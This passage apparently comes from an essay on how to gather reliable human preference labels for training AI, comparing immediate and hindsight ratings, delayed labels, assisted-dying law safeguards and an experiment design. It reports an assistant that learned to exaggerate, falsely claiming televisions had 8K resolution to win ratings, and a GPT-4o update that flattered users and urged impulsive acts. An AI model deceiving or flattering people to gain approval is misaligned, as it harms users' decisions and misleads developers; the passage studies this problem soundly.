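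Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried a simulated version of this. They were worried about a side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Someone who rates shopping advice before the product arrives has to guess how well it will suit her, and the chatbot's own words influence the guess. In simplified form, her two ratings depend on

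*V*(at once) = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

*V*(in hindsight) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *U*(*s*) is how good outcome *s* would be for her, and *b*(*s*) is how likely she thinks it is after talking to the chatbot. *w*(*s*) is its probability in a separate simulation of what happens next, which doesn't use the chatbot's claims. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot persuades her that a set with a 20% chance of suiting her has a 95% chance, the first value is 0.9 and the second is −0.6. Exaggeration raises *b* but not *w*, so a model trained on hindsight ratings gains nothing by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told her.

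They trained small open models as shopping assistants on ratings from a larger language model, which played the customer and simulated the outcomes. With immediate ratings, the simulated customers became steadily more satisfied while their purchases got worse. In one example, that assistant falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it. The version trained on hindsight ratings said truthfully that none did.

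They then tested two of the trained models with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the models, decided whether to buy an item and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Model trained on | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
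|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the model that served people better. For the model trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's initial satisfaction and the usefulness of their purchase. Ratings probably fell more among buyers than the average drop from 3.74 to 2.65, because people who bought nothing learned nothing new and had little reason to change their rating.

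The participants gave the second rating straight after learning the outcome, so waiting did not cause the fall. The researchers also gave them their requirements. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, so the new information corrected a factual mistake without testing anyone's values. Hindsight would help less with the kidney patients. If both doctors' forecasts proved accurate, Ben would learn nothing about whether ten extra years matter more than a long wait.

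Real outcomes also involve luck. If a committee gives a kidney to someone with a 95% chance of doing well and the transplant fails, its members might regret a sound decision. Simulating many possible outcomes and averaging the ratings would reduce this problem. But people rating what actually happened see only one outcome of one choice, and nobody finds out how the other patient would have fared with the kidney.

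### Short-term and long-term ratings at OpenAI

OpenAI ran into the problem with immediate ratings when it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users and also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

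Part of the training signal came from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual responses. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the update slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials reacted favourably.

OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a sensible response to an update that pleased people in the moment. A user who follows bad advice may well be dissatisfied a month later, as the shoppers were when they learned what they had bought.

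A user's delayed label can show that advice was bad only if he has found out that it was. Suppose a chatbot encourages a man to break off contact with his brother. A year later he may still be glad he did, because he has never heard his brother's side. His satisfaction has persisted, but it is weak evidence of what he would think if he heard his brother's side.

Long-term ratings also leave out people who stop using the product. Suppose that after a month 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and half of the other 300 have left. Among those who remain, 82% are satisfied. A developer would have to follow up with the people who left to find out that the true figure is 70%.

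### Wishes that are both settled and informed

Assisted-dying laws have to consider both whether a wish persists and whether it is informed, because a doctor who acts on a passing or ill-informed wish can't undo the result. The UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* would have let terminally ill adults in England and Wales get help to end their lives if, among other conditions, they had a "clear, settled and informed wish" to do so. A settled wish is roughly one that persists, and an informed wish meets part of the standard for stability under reflection.

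Under the version of the bill that the House of Commons sent to the House of Lords in 2025, a doctor first discusses the person's prognosis, the available treatments and palliative care with her. The person then signs a declaration, and a doctor assesses her. At least a week later, a second doctor assesses her independently. Both assessing doctors go over the medical information with her. If a review panel approves, she waits another 14 days, or 48 hours if she will probably die within a month, and then has to sign again. At five points, a doctor or the panel has to be satisfied that her wish is clear, settled and informed.

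The bill requires separate evidence that a person's wish is informed and that it is settled. It also puts the information before the waiting period, so she has something to think about while she waits. People who collect delayed labels usually give annotators nothing to think about in the meantime.

Even so, the process doesn't establish that she would keep her wish whatever she learned. The bill relies on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which a person must be *able* to use and weigh the relevant information, but someone who is able to weigh it may still not do so. Doctors could test her further by arguing against her decision, but that would put pressure on a dying person, and most people would rightly object. A researcher can challenge someone's answer to a hypothetical case about kidneys much more freely.

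The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir* (2026) lists five conditions. One is that the person can express her will in a free and informed way, but none requires her wish to be settled. After the doctor approves her request, she must wait at least two days before confirming it. If she confirms more than three months after the approval, the doctor must assess again whether her will is free and informed. The British bill requires time to pass before anyone acts on a wish, and the French text also treats a long gap as a reason to check the wish again. Both rules make sense, because a wish that lasts three weeks is less likely to be a passing mood, while a finding that someone was well informed three months ago may be out of date.

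The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said he would ask the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, to consider the waiting period, the doctors' union Les Généralistes-CSMF reported. The council upheld the law in August 2026. It found that the group review, the checks and the time limits together make it possible to establish that a person's will is free and informed, according to a summary by the Paris public hospital system, AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026). The law has been in force since late August, but AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can use it until the government issues the necessary decrees.

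The British bill is not law. The first version ran out of time in the House of Lords, where members proposed over 1,200 amendments, according to the Institute for Government. Another MP, Lauren Edwards, reintroduced it in June 2026 with only three minor amendments, the campaign group Humanists UK says in *Lauren Edwards MP’s Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill published* (2026). MPs rejected it in September at its second reading, the first debate and vote on the whole bill (Bone, 2026, *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons*).

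### The earlier label, the later one or neither

The House of Commons had therefore given two different answers to almost the same question. It voted 314 to 291 for the bill in 2025 and 286 to 270 against it in 2026, according to Christian Today's *MPs vote against assisted suicide in 'victory for hope, compassion and life'*. These totals don't show how many MPs changed sides, because fewer MPs voted in 2026 and both counts fell, support by 44 and opposition by five. Janet Daby, who had voted for the first bill, was one who did. She told the Commons that she had wrestled with herself afterwards and could not in good conscience vote for it again.

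In Parliament the later vote counts, at least until someone reintroduces the bill, but a value learner has no such rule for preferences that change. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, her later one, an average of the two or neither, and they answer that it depends on why the preference changed.

Daby, for instance, may have learned something by thinking about her unease, which would favour the later answer. Keswani and colleagues mention training methods that give more weight to recent choices, which suit legitimate changes of mind, and others that tolerate noisy labels, which suit random variation. A developer therefore has to know which is happening before choosing a method.

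Often the developer doesn't know why a person's two answers differ. If they differ only because of random errors, the later one is no better than the earlier. But if about a third of disagreements are lasting changes of mind, roughly what the shark study suggested, the later label matches the person's present view about two thirds of the time. That is a reason to lean towards the later label but not to delete the earlier one, since even a lasting change may have happened for a bad reason.

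A developer would usually do better to show her both answers and ask which one she stands by and why, much as Benjamin and colleagues did with students' inconsistent choices. When people are still working out what they think, Keswani and colleagues suggest presenting them with more cases and waiting for their preferences to form. Some people may never settle. Dev, for example, might see the point of both his answers and be unable to choose. The developer should then record that he has no settled view, and a system that relies on his judgment should not treat either answer as his preference.

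### Separating the effects of time and argument

A delayed label alone doesn't show whether a judgment would have survived an argument. Challenging the judgment can test this, but doesn't by itself show how long the challenge's effect will last. An experiment can measure both by randomly assigning people to a delay, a challenge, the two together or neither. Everyone first judges the same case, and those who don't receive the challenge read an unrelated text of the same length.

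| Group | Straight after the first judgment | Second judgment | Final repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unrelated text | Same day | One month after the second |
| Delay | Unrelated text | One month later | One month after the second |
| Challenge | Argument against the judgment | Same day | One month after the second |
| Both | Argument against the judgment | One month later | One month after the second |

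The group that gets both reads the argument at the start of the month, just as an applicant under the British bill hears the medical facts before she waits. If they read it at the end, the experiment couldn't show whether time to think makes a difference.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The delay group changes no more often than the group with neither | A month alone changes few answers; they might still not survive an argument |
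| The delay group changes more often, and keeps the new answers at the final repeat | Many of the changes were lasting, perhaps because people thought again or a passing mood had influenced the first answer |
| The challenge group changes more often than the group with neither, and keeps the new answers | The argument had a lasting effect, so many of the original judgments were inert or unsettled |
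| The challenge group changes more often, then mostly changes back | People may have deferred to the researcher, or forgotten the argument, or found an answer to it |
| The group with both changes more often than the challenge and delay groups | People may need time before they accept an argument |
| No group changes much | The judgments may be robust or entrenched, and only a positive control can help to tell which |

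A month after reading the argument, the challenge group gives its third judgment and the group with both gives its second. These judgments can also be compared, since the groups differ only in whether they had to answer right after reading the argument. If the challenge group is less likely to have changed its view, restating that view on the first day may have made its members reluctant to give it up.

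Under the rates assumed for the 1,000 judgments, 16% of the delay group and 44% of the challenge group would give a different second answer. With 250 people in each group, the margin of error on that 28-point difference would be about eight points, so the experiment would detect it easily. It would be much harder to tell whether a challenge has more effect after a month than on the same day, because that estimate combines all four groups and has a margin of about ten points.

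Dropout threatens the experiment more than the sample size does, because people in the delay group can leave before their second judgment, while those in the group with neither have little chance to. Suppose only 33% of the delay group return, about the share of Keswani and colleagues' attentive participants who completed three sessions, and 10% of those who return have changed their answer. The share of the whole group who changed could then be anything from 3%, if nobody who left had changed, to 70%, if all of them had. Researchers can reduce dropout by holding back most of the payment until the final repeat, and they should report how many people left each group.

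The results would describe groups and wouldn't certify any one person's label. One survived challenge is weak evidence about an individual, and even 30 are consistent with a reversal rate of nearly 10%. But a developer could run the experiment on a sample of each type of question. If a good challenge overturned 2% of judgments about whether a summary is clear and 40% of judgments about who should get a kidney, quick labels would probably be enough for the summaries, and the developer could spend most of the budget for challenges on the kidney questions.
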